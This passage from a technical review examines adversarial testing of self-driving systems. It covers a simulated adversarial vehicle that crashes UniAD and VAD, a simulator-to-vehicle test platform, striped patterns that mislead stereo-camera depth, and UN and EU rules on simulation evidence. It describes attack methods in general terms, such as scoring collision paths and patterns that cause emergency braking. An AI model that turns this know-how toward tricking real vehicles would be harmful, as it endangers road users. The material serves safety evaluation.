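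The adversary in this test is another vehicle, and the images themselves contain no perturbation. Each test has two drives through the same recorded traffic. In the first, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the platform records the tested car's path. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform gives each a score:

$$\text{Score}_i = p_i \; c_i^{\,w_c} \; e^{-w_j J_i}, \qquad c_i = \gamma^{\,t_i - 1}$$

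Here $p_i$ is the path's probability according to the prediction model, $t_i$ is the step at which it would first hit the tested car, and $J_i$ measures how jerky the motion is. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ balance these terms, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher. The attacking vehicle follows the highest-scoring path in the second drive, so the attack uses one earlier drive and then stays fixed.

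Geng and colleagues ran the test on more than 500 recorded traffic segments. The overall driving score combines the share of the route completed with measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort.

| Model and traffic | Driving score | Route completion | Segments completed | No-collision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary | 0.683 | 0.905 | 0.867 | 0.892 |
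| UniAD, adversarial | 0.356 | 0.679 | 0.398 | 0.550 |
| VAD, ordinary | 0.615 | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.854 |
| VAD, adversarial | 0.340 | 0.648 | 0.408 | 0.574 |

The driving score fell by 48 percent for UniAD and 45 percent for VAD. Both models stayed within the drivable area about as well as before, so the drop came mainly from collisions and unfinished segments.

Geng and colleagues attribute the failure in their example scene to the other vehicle rather than to image quality, but their own check of the images makes this less certain. UniAD's average precision in detecting objects fell from 37.9 percent on the original images to 18.5 percent on the generated ones. Images from two earlier generators gave lower precision (14.5 and 16.4 percent), and UniAD's score for mapping the road surface fell much less, from 69.2 to 63.1 percent. But a system that detects other vehicles only half as well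 is at a clear disadvantage when one of them cuts in.

The drives in ordinary traffic used the same generator and mostly succeeded, so poor images alone don't explain the collapse. Poor images could still make it worse, because a late detection that does no harm in steady traffic may cause a collision when another vehicle cuts in. Giving a planner the exact positions of the other vehicles in the same adversarial traffic would show how many collisions poor perception caused.

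Some collisions may also have been unavoidable. The score is higher for earlier collisions and doesn't account for whether any driver could have escaped, and the other vehicle doesn't brake when the tested car changes path. The tested model received new images only twice per second, so at 36 kilometres per hour the car travels 5 metres between images. This half-second delay can cause a crash when another vehicle cuts in, even if the car could otherwise have avoided it.

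### Linking the simulator to physical vehicles

A test platform can instead connect the simulator to real hardware. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one with three layers. The top layer, built on CARLA, gives testers a common interface for choosing attacks and controlling the evaluation. The middle layer simulates the traffic scenario, vehicles and sensors. The bottom layer sends the simulation's control commands to physical vehicles in a matching real setting.

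This arrangement supports tests at three levels of realism. Software-in-the-loop tests run entirely in simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add physical equipment, such as a driving cockpit from which a person can interrupt the system. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use a real vehicle. The platform includes 23 digital attacks and 10 that change the appearance of physical objects. Liu and colleagues list two small laboratory vehicles and several commercial cars, including Teslas, among the vehicles it can test.

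*MetAdv*, a three-page demonstration paper, reports no collision rates or other test results and doesn't compare simulated with physical outcomes. It describes a way to test whether simulated failures transfer to physical vehicles but provides no evidence that they do. It proposes to record drivers' brain activity, eye movements and takeovers, and to judge a system's robustness by how often drivers take over. Takeovers are an ambiguous measure because a nervous driver may intervene when the car was about to recover, and an inattentive driver may miss a real failure. An experiment to measure transfer would run the same attack at all three levels from matching starting conditions and report how many of the simulated failures recur at each.

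The best recent evidence from physical sensors concerns stereo cameras. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns can make these cameras misjudge how far away an obstacle is. The patterns affected two conventional distance-estimation algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. One of the cameras placed obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close.

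In a real driving test, a half-second disturbance was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The researchers then used CARLA to show that the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour, at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second. The physical tests took place at a controlled facility, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

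In this study, the perception error appears with real cameras as well as in the simulator, and simulation extends the result to other speeds. Wang and colleagues divided the work similarly in the stop-sign study. They measured missed detections on a real road and used the simulator only for the car's response. A poor renderer therefore can't create the original error, although the vehicle model and the timing can still affect the result.

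The stereo result shows that an attacker isn't always necessary. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says that such errors can happen naturally, and the University of Florida gives fence stripes as an example of a repeating pattern. The result doesn't show that per-step pixel perturbations transfer to real cars, because it needs no adversarial machine learning. Rampazzi also points out that sudden braking can endanger the vehicles behind, but a simulation with no following traffic would record it as a harmless stop.

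### Worst cases, probabilities and passed tests

A failure found by adversarial search shows that a damaging perturbation exists in the simulator, but not how often cars would fail on the road. Zhou and colleagues' attack caused a collision in all 1,000 simulated runs without a driver or emergency braking, but that rate applies only when someone carries out the attack, with the assumed access, in one of four scenarios. The probability of an accident also depends on how often anyone attempts the attack and obtains that access, which a simulator can't measure. Past attack frequencies are also a poor guide, because attackers can change their behaviour once a method becomes known.

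The worst case may be too unlikely to ever occur through natural disturbances. A gradient-sign pattern for a network with 153,600 inputs raises or lowers each input, and the chance that random noise matches all of those directions is one in $2^{153{,}600}$. Patterns that match only partly can also do harm, but random noise of the same strength had almost no effect in the driving tests. A car that fails under the computed pattern may therefore still handle ordinary sensor noise.

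A tester can estimate how often an attack makes the car fail by drawing starting states at random from the conditions in which the car will operate and running the same attack from each. If none of 300 drives fails, the failure rate under that attack is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The estimate applies only to that simulator, that attack and that choice of starting states. A stronger attack could succeed much more often from the same starting states.

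Running 300 different perturbations from one starting state doesn't support the same calculation. The search selects each perturbation based on earlier results, so the perturbations aren't independent samples of conditions the car will meet on the road. If none succeeds, the result applies only to the kinds of perturbation tried, their size limit, that starting state and the number of drives run.

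Testers can check how much confidence a pass justifies by running the same search on software with a known weakness, such as a version trained without images of curves. If the search doesn't find that weakness within its budget, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. Testers can also plot the worst result so far against the number of drives. If the worst result was still getting worse when the budget ran out, the search stopped too early.

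### What regulators require of simulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, including a shared method for validating them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries under a separate agreement, such as the United States. Those countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law unless they notify the forum that they cannot, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

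The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, the working group's co-chair explained when the drafts reached the forum in March (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). They don't set a list of simulated tests that every car must pass. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. An adversarial failure would therefore be evidence for or against that argument.

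Simulation counts as evidence alongside track tests and real-world driving, but manufacturers must justify their use of it. An amendment included in the proposed global regulation that went to the vote requires them to document each simulation toolchain's scope and limitations, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). rFpro, which sells simulation software, gives more detail on an earlier draft in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. It says manufacturers must also document assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error, and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

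Regulation No. 185 also requires the tests to cover enough of the conditions in which the system will operate. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, another supplier of testing software, quotes a provision under which assessors check whether the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests supports the safety case. Manufacturers must also use suitable techniques to explore the range of scenario parameters. Adversarial search could be one such technique, although it finds individual failures and doesn't measure coverage.

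In Foretellix's account, the requirement closest to perception testing is that scenarios must include failure situations, such as a faulty sensor. A deliberate change to an image from a working camera is a different problem. A manufacturer who uses tests of such changes as evidence has a duty to document the toolchain's limitations, and one may be that a detector performs similarly on ordinary simulated and real images but responds differently to perturbed ones. A per-step attack can depend on small differences that an average over ordinary images hides, so the toolchain needs a separate comparison on perturbed images.

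European Union law has addressed simulation credibility since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, covers how to assess the credibility of virtual toolchains, including what manufacturers must document. The UN rules on driver control assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, have an annex on the same subject.

UN experts have discussed allowing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations, using Regulation No. 185 as a starting point. A meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. Safety margins matter because a car that stays in its lane by 5 centimetres in simulation could still leave it on the road if the simulator's error can be 10 centimetres.

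The international standard on scenario-based safety evaluation gives guidance only for automated driving on limited-access highways and does not address cybersecurity or misuse, according to the scope published in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. It therefore does not cover attacks through the car's internal data or any attack on a city street. The cybersecurity exclusion would not apply to a stereo camera that misjudges distance because of a striped fence beside a highway, since no attacker is involved.
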